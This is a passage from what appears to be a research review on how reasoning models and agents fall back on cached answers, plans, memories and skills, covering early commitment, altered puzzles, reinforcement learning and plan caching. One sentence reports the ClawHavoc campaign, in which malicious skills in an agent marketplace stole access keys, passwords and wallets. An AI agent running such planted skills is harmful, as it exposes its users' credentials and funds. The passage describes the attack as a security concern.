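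Doubt in the text is a reasonable sign that the answer was uncertain, but a poor guide to when it changed. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. These made up 4.5% of steps in ordinary responses, but 2.0% in responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout. Backtracking alone was rare in both groups, but about three times as common in the ordinary responses. The timing was less consistent. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider shortly after a shift in the probe's prediction, but this didn't hold on the hard questions, and GPT-OSS tended to reconsider before the shift.

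Even when reasoning helps, a model often keeps reasoning after it has settled on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked only at cases in which reasoning had improved the model's output, and found that confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest jump came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, depending on the test, but only 13% to 23% of the way through a Gemma 4 model's reasoning.

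These findings give developers a reason to stop the reasoning early. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once a probe was 95% confident, which saved 68% of the tokens on recall questions and kept 97% of the original performance. Stopping early makes a confident first answer final, so the lost 3% includes questions that the model would have got right if it had continued.

### Acting first and explaining afterwards

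Robots and cars can perform better when they choose an action before writing any reasoning. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into actions. They scored one task, giving a driving direction, by F1, which combines the share of a model's choices that are correct with the share of correct choices it finds.

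When the model reasoned before acting, it scored 72.1%. Replacing its reasoning with text that didn't match the scene cut the score to 11.8%, and reversing only the directions in its own text cut it to 16.8%. The written reasoning clearly affected the command, but it had less effect when the model had to plot a path. In that task, the mismatched text increased the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

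Lin and colleagues then trained a version to choose the direction before explaining it. It scored 74.5%, slightly better than both the version that reasoned first and one that never wrote reasoning (73.5%). The explanation can't have influenced the action, because the model had not written it yet. In a robot-arm test, success rates were 62.0% without reasoning, 67.1% with reasoning first and 69.2% with the action first. Training the model to explain its actions may have improved the fast policy.

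These versions differ in their training as well as in the order of their output, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the order. A fairer comparison uses the same weights for both orders. A driving model trained on both formats scored 74.0% when it acted first and 71.7% when it reasoned first. Weaker models can still benefit from reasoning before they act. The least trained driving model improved from 63.7% without reasoning to 68.9% with it, while the two better-trained ones lost a little over one point.

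The experiment with mismatched text also doesn't show what happens in ordinary use. A model may follow misleading reasoning that researchers insert, yet its own reasoning may merely agree with its first inclination. The models Cox and colleagues studied could judge anachronisms without reasoning, but when given reasoning that supported a wrong answer, they changed a correct answer more than half the time.

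### From "decided early" to "taken over"

An early decision is a takeover only if the model could have deliberated, would then have chosen differently, and acted on the cached response anyway. Early probes and unchanged answers are mainly evidence about the last condition. When DeepSeek-R1 recalls what a term means and then writes several paragraphs about it, the extra text wastes tokens, but this is not a takeover because deliberation would have given the same answer.

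An early wrong answer that never changes doesn't show that deliberation was displaced either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, Datta and colleagues recorded an accuracy of 5.2%, while 39.2% of answers never changed, so at least 34% of the questions had the same wrong answer from start to finish. The model probably couldn't have solved most of them with any amount of reasoning, in which case the early answer didn't displace reasoning that would have done better.

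Two other findings also don't establish that the model was capable of reaching the right answer. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that full reasoning often ends in the same wrong answer that the model gave without reasoning. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a model answering questions about images had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning in 33.8% of its errors.

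A small experiment in *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) comes closer. Jo told Qwen3-8B that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The user has to drive because the car must be there. In every condition, 85% to 100% of the sampled responses recommended walking, even with up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning. But the model gave ten correct answers, nine of them in thinking mode.

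Jo also used a second model trained to answer questions about activations. Given the activations from just before the recommendation, it answered "walk" for five of the six correct responses Jo examined. This is consistent with walking being the default and reasoning occasionally overriding it, though six responses are very few. The rare correct answers suggest that the original model has the knowledge it needs, but they don't establish that its usual deliberation would have chosen driving, because most of its long reasoning still ended with walking.

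Changing when a model commits to an answer can provide stronger evidence. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which can fill in words out of order and so may settle on an answer before finishing the reasoning that appears above it. Delaying the answer improved accuracy in all three models tested, compared with delaying part of the reasoning by the same amount, so early commitment had caused some of their errors. But the test format reserved a place for the answer, which encouraged early commitment, so the benefit may not carry over to models that write from left to right.

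### An experiment that could show a takeover

To show that reasoning could have corrected a choice but didn't, researchers would need to remove the model's early inclination without impairing its ability to reason. They could adapt the car-wash question for this.

1. Write pairs of questions in which the usual response is right in one and wrong in the other. Someone who only wants a coffee from a café 100 metres away should walk, while someone who wants to wash a car should drive.
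2. Check that the model can deliberate. It should know that a car has to be at the car wash, and it should reach the right answer when asked to work through the consequences of each option.
3. Find the activations that predict "walk" or "drive" before the reasoning starts. Set them halfway between their averages for the two answers, then let the model reason without further interference.
4. Run each question many times, with and without this change. As a control, make a change of the same size in an unrelated direction.

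The invented figures below show how often the model might recommend walking.

| Result | Coffee: walking is right | Car wash: driving is right |
|---|---|---|
| No change, or the unrelated change | 98% | 90% |
| Inclination removed, if it had caused a takeover | 95% | 10% |
| Inclination removed, if this only disrupts the model | 50% | 50% |
| Inclination removed, if it had no effect on the choice | 98% | 90% |

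The second row would be good evidence of a takeover, because the model's reasoning would then distinguish the two questions and reach the right answer to both. The coffee question matters because a change that simply pushed the model toward driving would correct the car-wash answers but make the coffee answers wrong. If removing the inclination made no difference, the fault would more likely lie in the reasoning itself.

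Researchers need many runs because the outcome of a single chain of thought can depend on luck. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) took points in a model's reasoning where the model answered correctly if forced to answer immediately, and generated new continuations from each. At the 12 points where the original reasoning had gone on to a wrong answer, 47.9% of the new continuations kept the correct one. At the other points, 98.0% did. Reasoning can therefore also replace a correct early answer with a wrong one, so counting only the mistakes that reasoning corrects would overstate its value.

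## When does a familiar pattern override the facts of a problem?

A model can reason at length about a problem and still give the answer to a more familiar one. People make the same mistake, and psychologists have studied it since the 1940s as the Einstellung effect, in which experience with one method keeps someone from finding a better one.

### Water jars and chess moves

In 1942, Abraham Luchins published an experiment in which people measured out water using three jars. Given jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the 127-unit jar, then pouring from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). The same method solved all five practice problems. Luchins then asked for 18 units from jars of 15, 39 and 3. The practised method still worked, but it was easier to fill the 15 and the 3. Most people who had practised used the long method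 anyway, while almost everyone who had not practised used the short one.

The practised method fails on some problems, such as getting 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3, where the solution is 28 − 3. In ordinary conditions, 58% of participants could not solve a problem of this kind. When the experimenters told schoolchildren that the test was timed and would affect their grades, 95 out of 98 failed.

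Expertise does not prevent the effect. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) gave 17 expert and 17 novice players a position with a familiar attacking move that was good and a better move elsewhere on the board. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move. Eye tracking showed that these players kept looking at the corner of the board where the familiar move was, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away from it. In earlier experiments by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, experts kept looking at the familiar solution even while they reported searching for alternatives. Other experts found the better solution when the position did not contain the familiar one. So the players deliberated, but the familiar idea biased their search. In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder, and none of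 Sheridan and Reingold's experts chose it.

A model that gives the familiar answer to an altered problem may have done so for any of three reasons:

1. Deliberation never ran, and the model answered without working through the facts.
2. Deliberation ran on a misread problem, so the reasoning may have been sound but started from the wrong facts.
3. Deliberation ran and lost. The reasoning registered the facts, but the answer followed the familiar pattern anyway.

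The remedy depends on why the familiar pattern overrode the facts. More reasoning should help if the model did not deliberate at all. If it misread the question, more reasoning will not correct the mistake unless the model rereads the question. If it did reason about the facts but the pattern still determined its answer, more reasoning may do nothing.

### Altered problems and longer reasoning

Many of these errors in older language models came from not reasoning at all. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, wrote 150 puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat colony doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The tempting answer for when the cave was half full is 30 days, but the right answer is 59. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to 80% of the puzzles and the right one to 5%. When told to use algebra,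 it wrote out steps and gave the tempting answer to only 29%, but its correct answers rose only to 28% because it made other mistakes. ChatGPT-4 got 96% right and never gave the tempting answer, though it did so on 10% of the puzzles when told to answer without explaining.

Reasoning models can reinterpret a changed condition to fit a familiar problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 84 mathematics problems, adapted from the AIME competition and the MATH500 collection, and 80 puzzles, each altered so that the usual solution no longer applies. For the mathematics, one language model proposed the changes, another filtered them, and a human expert checked that each new problem was valid and had a different answer. Many of the altered puzzles are trivial. For example, a famous puzzle asks how many rabbits a pair will produce if every pair keeps breeding,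 and the answer follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. One reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and worked out the Fibonacci sequence. Another problem stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and a model treated the statement as a typing error.

Four of the models could run with thinking on or off, which allows a comparison on the same weights.

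| Model | Altered AIME, thinking off | Altered AIME, thinking on | Altered puzzles, thinking off | Altered puzzles, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% | 29.6% | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7% | 20.8% | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% | 46.1% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7% | 46.7% | 73.3% | 52.8% |

Thinking made the Qwen models perform much worse, made Claude perform worse mainly on the puzzles, and made little difference to Gemini. The researchers told every model to reason step by step even with thinking off, so these figures compare long reasoning with short reasoning rather than with none.

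To distinguish misreading the altered conditions from losing track of them later, Jang and colleagues had another model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected those conditions. On the puzzles, Qwen3-235B passed this check 97.4% of the time with thinking on and 86.2% with it off. Among the responses that passed, only 38.5% were correct with thinking on, compared with 74.2% with it off. An initial misreading therefore cannot explain why thinking made this model worse at the puzzles. It does explain part of why thinking hurt Qwen3-32B on the altered AIME problems, where the model passed the check 76.8% of the time with thinking on and 90.8% with it off. The distinction between the two failures is not sharp, since a model can read the word "permanently" correctly at first and reinterpret it twenty paragraphs later.

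The researchers compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with a solution to the original problem and a solution to the altered one, and recorded which it resembled more. They did not count how often a model restored the original problem outright. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs resembled the original solution, then dropped sharply. In wrong answers, the resemblance to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on.

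This suggests that stopping early might help. When the researchers cut Qwen3-32B's thinking short and made it answer, the model did better on the altered AIME problems but much worse on the originals.

| Thinking allowed | Altered AIME | Original AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| No imposed limit | 29.6% | 72.8% |

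A cached policy can therefore shape the chain of thought as well as replace it. Training on hard problems had taught Qwen3-32B a way of reasoning that usually works, and with enough room to reason, the model applied it even where a shorter look at the facts would have worked better. A developer could not fix this by setting a shorter reasoning limit for every problem, because the limit that helps on altered problems severely hurts performance on ordinary ones.

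Users sometimes make typing errors, so some of these overrides may have been reasonable guesses about what the user meant. Telling the model that the problem contained no errors and should be followed as written raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.6%, depending on the wording. Such guesses may therefore explain part of the effect, but many errors remained.

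### Riddles without a trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet, changed a few words in each to remove the trick, and gave the altered versions to both people and newer models. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

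Nine models answered every question ten times, giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. None used thinking. A hundred adults each answered three riddles and three look-alikes with no time limit.

| | Genuine riddles | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |

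The last three rows show the newest models tested from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 90.8% of the models' errors on look-alikes, the model answered as if there were a trick when there was none.

Memory seems to be part of the cause. Given the first 40% of a genuine riddle, some models could continue it almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve its look-alike. But a model can remember a riddle without applying the remembered answer to the look-alike. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini looked for a trick in about 3% of look-alikes and Claude in about 78%.

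These results are consistent with the explanation that deliberation never ran, but they do not establish it. Fascendini and colleagues did not check whether the models had detected the changed words, and they had no thinking condition to show whether longer reasoning would have corrected the answers. Ending a question with "How is this possible?" also encourages a clever reply. The researchers accept that expecting a trick may be statistically sensible, and they gave credit for unusual answers that resolved the question.

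Similar errors appear in more technical subjects. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that performance dropped by more than 20% on average when models moved from classic probability problems to disguised or altered versions. In the classic Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing one, and the contestant does better by switching to the other. Several models still recommended switching in an altered version where staying was the right choice. In *MedEinst* (2026), a test of medical diagnosis, larger models were no better at revising a familiar diagnosis when the case contained subtle evidence against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on ordinary cases but had a trap rate of 60.9%, significantly higher than less capable models had.

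Worked examples in a prompt can act like the practice problems in Luchins's experiment. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) found that they made models 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to solve a problem from scientific knowledge, and more likely to extrapolate from the examples. Ten examples produced nearly the full effect. The shift happened whether or not it improved accuracy, which rose in geoscience and fell in economics for all four models. An agent that puts records of past tasks into its own prompt may be giving itself the same kind of practice.

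### Numbers that cannot be right

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models can fail to use an ability they have. Models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps. One source, an analyst, described a plausible method and gave statistics that were valid in one version of the chat and impossible in another. In the impossible version, the analyst had studied 2,400 accounts and reported an estimate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of uncertainty around the estimate) of 74.97% to 75.03%. With that many accounts, the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%.

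The models had to give their own estimate. The researchers measured how far it moved toward the analyst:

influence = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the others. If the analyst reports 75% and the others average 46%, an estimate of 60.5% gives an influence of 0.5.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, the analyst's influence on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 0.58 and 0.48. Describing a sound method without statistics already gave the analyst considerable influence, which is reasonable. Valid statistics added more. Impossible statistics should have added nothing, but across the six models they added about 74% as much as valid ones did.

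When the six models were shown only the analyst's claim and told to review it, each identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. They did worse with the subtler flaws in the other two scenarios, and almost never caught the marketing one, so lack of knowledge explains some of the results. The review prompt also made the models criticize every valid claim, so the high detection rates are partly due to the instruction to look for faults.

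Because the researchers also read the models' reasoning, they could partly separate cases where a model didn't check the facts from cases where it checked them but followed the familiar pattern anyway. In the customer scenario, the three Claude models questioned the impossible interval in their written reasoning in only 15% to 29% of cases. When they did question it, they still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time. In one response, Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's figure as the most rigorous and adopted it exactly. The model is unlikely to have misread the interval, because it pointed out the fault.

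Turning thinking on did not make models better at checking the numbers. Pradhan and Goley tested three Claude models and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, and in every case the influence of impossible statistics was within 0.03 of the influence of valid ones, although their baseline for another test shows a wider gap of 0.08 for Sonnet 4.5. Thinking often made the models more responsive to the analyst's description of the method.

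A checklist naming the exact kinds of flaw had mixed results. The researchers conclude that it produced general scepticism, because most models that gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less to valid ones. But their figures show that the drop was larger for impossible statistics in some models. With the checklist, GPT-5.4's influence score fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones, while Opus 4.5's fell by 0.39 and 0.18. For these two models, at least, deliberation that included the check would have given a different estimate. That comes close to a takeover, though the checklist supplied an idea that the models had mostly not generated themselves.

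### When reinforcement learning loosens a habit

Reasoning models get much of their training from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to reward. This training might explain why they stick with a familiar action when the facts call for a different one, since the familiar action usually earns the reward. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in a small artificial world where they could calculate the best choice exactly.

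In their game, a key normally opens a locked chest, but fails 20% of the time by bad luck. For some chests the rule has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. Every failure looks the same. If a fraction ν of chests have changed, the probability that this one has, after k failures of the key, is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

With ν at 5%, π is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has one attempt left, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π), so switching to the hammer is better once π passes 44%. The best player tries the key twice and then uses the hammer.

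Small language models trained from scratch on 9 million games in which a scripted player switched with probability π(k) learned to switch with the same probability. Reinforcement learning then made them more decisive, both about switching and about not switching.

| Situation | Better choice | Chance of choosing the hammer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure, 5% of chests changed | Key | 22% | 10% |
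| Two failures, 5% changed | Hammer | 56% | 77% |
| One failure, 30% changed | Hammer | 67% | 84% |

But this depended on the models already trying the hammer often enough. The training method has a model make a group of attempts at each problem, then compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and the model has nothing to learn from. The model can learn to switch only from groups in which at least one attempt switches and succeeds, which is the condition in the paper's title.

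When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made early switching rare in the original games, at most one in 232 decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to switch early. Training kept rewarding the key and cut the small remaining chance of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. So the same method can make a model either more responsive to evidence or less.

The expected number of groups of attempts containing a winning switch predicted whether a run would learn to switch. The chance was 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35 and 90% with 80. Suppose one attempt in 2,000 switches and wins, and a run has 25,600 groups of four attempts. About 51 groups will contain a success, and the researchers' formula gives the run roughly a 70% chance of learning to switch. If only one attempt in 20,000 succeeds, the chance falls to about 4%. More training can make up for this, and with four to eight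 times the usual amount, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. Runs that learned to switch usually did so for all nine rules tested, even those where they had hardly ever tried the alternative.

This may explain why larger models stick to familiar patterns. If training problems almost always mean what they appear to mean, a model is rarely rewarded for noticing an odd condition. Pradhan and Goley's source experiment offers some support. They followed a model called OLMo 3 through successive stages of training and found that it became better at recognizing unsuitable methods, but its ability to discount impossible numbers stayed close to zero. They suggest that published statistics are nearly always consistent, so training gives little reason to check them. Neither study tested this explanation by adding exceptions to a large model's training.

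The game also makes switching easier than an altered puzzle does, because the model sees a key fail, while a model that solves the wrong rabbit problem gets no sign of its mistake. The small models choose each action without writing any reasoning, so the experiment shows how training changes a fast policy's response to evidence, but it cannot distinguish cases where deliberation never ran from cases where it misread the facts or was overridden. In an early test on OLMo-3-7B, a much larger model, full training made the model switch more often after a failure. It still switched less often for rules it had learned more strongly, 74% of the time compared with 95% for weaker ones.

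## What goes wrong when agents store plans and replay them?

Training puts cached policies into a model's weights. Developers can also keep them outside the model, as plans, written rules or programs that an agent looks up when it faces a familiar task. The weights then stay the same while this external store grows.

### Chunking in Soar

One of the earliest explicit versions is chunking, which John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell built into Soar in the 1980s. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a program meant to model general intelligence, and its long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. When those rules don't settle what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse. It then sets up a subproblem and uses search to find a result. Chunking turns that result into a new rule. Soar traces back through its reasoning to find which facts about the original situation the result depended on. Those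 facts become the rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action.

Suppose a delivery robot running Soar stands in a hallway and has no rule for choosing between two doors. It searches ahead, finds that the left door is the shorter way to the kitchen, and takes it. Soar then stores a rule to prefer the left door whenever the robot is in this hallway and needs to reach the kitchen. Next time, the rule fires without an impasse or a search.

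Soar builds a rule from a trace of the facts its reasoning used, but it has trouble when the reasoning depended on something being absent. If the robot accepted the left door because its search found no obstacle, the rule may not include the absence of an obstacle as a condition. The rule will then fire even on a day when a cleaner has roped off the door. Soar's designers called such rules overgeneral. A search would have found the rope, but Soar searches only at an impasse, and the rule that causes this takeover also prevents the impasse.

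### A plan cache, step by step

Developers of language-model agents have returned to storing and replaying plans mainly to save money. Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (*Agentic Plan Caching*, 2025) built a plan cache for agents in which a large model plans and a small one carries out the plan. One of their examples is a question about company accounts.

1. **Describe the task.** A cheap model reduces the request to a keyword without names or numbers. A question about Costco's working capital ratio in 2019 becomes "working capital ratio".
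2. **Look it up.** The system searches the cache for exactly that keyword.
3. **On a miss, plan from scratch.** The large model asks the small one for Costco's total current assets ($23,485 million) and total current liabilities ($23,237 million), then divides them to get 1.01.
4. **Store a template.** After a successful run, one filter strips out the reasoning and another removes the company, the year and the figures. The template says to retrieve the two totals and divide the first by the second.
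5. **On a hit, adapt the template.** When someone asks about Best Buy in 2021, a small planner fills in the new details and gets 12,540 / 10,521 = 1.19. The large model does no work.

Caching cut costs by 50.31% on average and kept 96.61% of the accuracy of an agent that always used the large planner. It also cut latency by 27.28%, though Zhang and colleagues measured this on only 100 questions from FinanceBench, a test about company accounts. Caching lowered accuracy on FinanceBench from 91.0% to 85.5%. The small planner scored 54.0% without templates, so the templates preserved much of what the large planner had worked out.

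Zhang and colleagues also tried accepting keywords that were merely similar.

| Similarity required for a match | Tasks that used a cached plan | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Above 80% | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Above 60% | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

From the first row to the last, the share of tasks that used a cached plan rose by 18 percentage points and accuracy fell by 8.5 points. If nothing else changed, nearly half of those additional tasks went from a correct answer to a wrong one.

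The published algorithm also keeps using the small planner after a cache hit until the task ends. It uses the large planner only when the cache has no match, so the large planner can't correct a bad match. The system is meant to store templates only from runs with correct outputs, which is easy on a benchmark with an answer key but much harder for an agent in use.

### Acting first and checking in the background

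*AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026) lets agents act on a cached plan while a language model is still planning. The agents move objects, cook and play games in simulated environments, where one plan often predicts the next. For example, the plan after "go grasp target" was "put into container" 59.7% of the time.

The cache stores pairs of consecutive plans, along with the range of conditions in which each pair has occurred, such as how many objects the agent was holding. It discards pairs that don't fit the current state and scores the others by

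S(i → j) = C(i → j) × N_conf(j) / N_cand(j)

where C is how often plan j has followed plan i, N_cand is how often j has been a candidate, and N_conf is how often the language model has gone on to confirm it. A pair that has occurred 20 times but whose second plan the model confirms only 40% of the time scores 8. It loses to a pair that has occurred 12 times with a confirmation rate of 90%, which scores 10.8.

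When the language model's answer arrives, the system compares it with what the agent has done in the meantime. If they match, the system raises the counts. Otherwise, the agent drops its current plan and switches to the model's. If the cache has no suitable plan, the agent waits for the model.

Across four benchmarks and three models, this raised task success by 22% on average, reduced latency by 65% and halved token use. The background model was essential, as agents that only followed common plan sequences did much worse than agents that consulted GPT-5. This was partly because the world had changed, for example when another agent had already picked up the object.

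A takeover in this system should end when the model's answer arrives, but by then the agent may have completed several actions. That is a minor problem if it has walked to the wrong table but a serious one if it has sent an email. Once the model confirms the current plan, the system also doesn't consult it again until the plan is finished, so a change in the room during that time could go unnoticed.

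### One changed constraint

The accounts example can produce a false match, as these invented figures show. A bank's agent has stored the working-capital template. A new request asks for the ratio for a chain of shops, but tells the agent to leave out inventory because the lender doesn't count it. The chain has current assets of $12,000 million, including $5,000 million of inventory, and current liabilities of $10,000 million. The template gives 12,000 / 10,000 = 1.20, but the correct answer is 7,000 / 10,000 = 0.70. If the lender requires a ratio of at least 1, replaying the cached plan would lead the lender to approve a loan it should refuse.

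| Safeguard | Would it catch the change? |
|---|---|
| Exact keyword match | Probably not, because the keyword is supposed to omit details of the particular problem |
| Small planner adapting the template | Possibly, because it sees the whole request, but its prompt tells it to keep the template's structure |
| Replaying the template on the Costco question | No, because the old question still gives 1.01 |
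| Checking that the answer is a plausible ratio | No, because 1.20 is an ordinary value |
| A stored condition that the template is only for ratios that include inventory | Yes, if someone thought to write it down |
| Matching every constraint in the request to a step in the plan | Yes, because no step removes inventory |
| A fresh plan from the large model | Yes, if it reads the request correctly, but it costs what the cache was meant to save |

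This case is dangerous because the plan runs without any visible failure. If the accounts had lacked one of the totals, the agent could have noticed the failure and responded.

Stricter matching can also make an agent miss plans it could reuse. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (Li, Wu and Tan, 2025) gives the example of two requests to a personal assistant, one for a ticket from Hefei to Beijing the day after tomorrow and the other for a ticket from Changsha to Shanghai tomorrow. The same plan would serve both, but a comparison of their full texts rates them as too different. The paper's system therefore removes the dates and cities before it compares requests, then puts the new ones into the old plan. It correctly judged whether requests were similar about 95% of the time.

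The two kinds of error have very different costs. A missed match means another 25 seconds of planning and about 7 cents in fees, in the example they timed. A false match can give the user the wrong plan. Reuse is worthwhile when

q × L < S

where q is the probability that the match is false, L is the loss from acting on the wrong plan and S is the saving from not planning again. If the time and fee together are worth 50 cents and a wrong ticket costs $100, q has to be below 0.5%. A weather query could tolerate a far higher error rate, so a single similarity threshold for every task makes little sense.

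### How stored mistakes spread

Many agents store records of whole tasks and put the ones most similar to a new task into the prompt as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents, one for answering questions about medical records, one for planning a car's path and one for identifying network attacks. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, which helps only if the stored output was good.

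| What the agent stores | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed starter set | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks whose output agrees with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with later deletion of records that led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

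Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that learned nothing new, and the difference was clear for the first two agents. To check that errors in the records were responsible, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. Under the two looser storage rules, the improvement grew as the agent completed more tasks, which is consistent with errors passing from old records into new ones.

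Deleting records also requires a good judge of which ones have been useful. When a language model made that judgment, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also tended to follow retrieved examples.

Rules that an agent infers from its records can spread errors less directly. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a wrong rule can lead an agent to infer the same rule again. Suppose an agent in a simulated house wrongly concludes that mugs are always in cabinets. It searches the cabinets first in its next twenty tasks, and those searches go into its records. When it later summarizes the records, it may write the same rule again. Deleting the original rule leaves the twenty records in place, along with any new rules that came from them.

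The evidence for the complete loop is only a correlation. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged if the agent had a flagged rule in its prompt when it produced the records the new rules were drawn from. The largest difference was 55 percentage points. But a hard type of task could cause both rules to be flagged without any error passing from one to the other.

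Their evidence against keeping inferred rules is stronger. They built an agent that keeps only records and outcomes. For each new task, it either uses relevant records directly or writes new guidance from them and discards that guidance after the task. They compared it with a version that stored the guidance for later tasks.

| Model and test | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
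| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Wang and colleagues also gave Qwen3-Coder-Next deliberately correct or wrong rules on 30 tasks that involved using apps. It succeeded on 23% without rules, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. That is about five more tasks with correct rules than with none, and about one fewer with wrong rules. Correct rules clearly help, so the difficulty is in recognizing them. When GPT-5.5 vetted new rules before storage, an agent that relied on stored rules improved from 38.7% to 46.0% on shopping tasks. Adding the vetted rules to the agent that discards its guidance lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%.

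### Skills from people and skills from agents

A skill is a more complete kind of stored procedure, often a folder with instructions and scripts. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey that traces the idea back to architectures such as Soar, define a skill as

S = (C, π, T, R)

where C is a test of whether the skill applies, π is the policy it follows, T is a test of whether it has finished and R is the interface through which other programs call it. In these terms, Soar's overgeneral rule has a sound π and a faulty C. The working-capital template has no C beyond its keyword.

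Jiang and colleagues report results from SkillsBench, a benchmark that compares agents with and without skills. Curated skills raised pass rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3. Jiang and colleagues attribute the loss to wrong or overly specific rules. The average loss is small, and individual tasks may have had larger gains or losses, but the result is consistent with the finding that agents are poor at deciding which of their own lessons to keep.

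Skills from other people can also be unsafe. In the ClawHavoc campaign, attackers placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace for agents and used them to steal access keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

### Compiling skills into programs

An agent using a written skill still reads it and works out each step every time. Several groups have tried to compile skills, which means turning the routine parts into a program that runs without the model.

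Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compile 87 SkillsBench tasks from the instructions alone. On 32 tasks, a compiled program visibly failed, which gave the model a signal to start deliberating, and it recovered by going back to the original skill. On another 10, a program returned a wrong answer without any error, so the model had no such signal, and 9 of those tasks scored zero.

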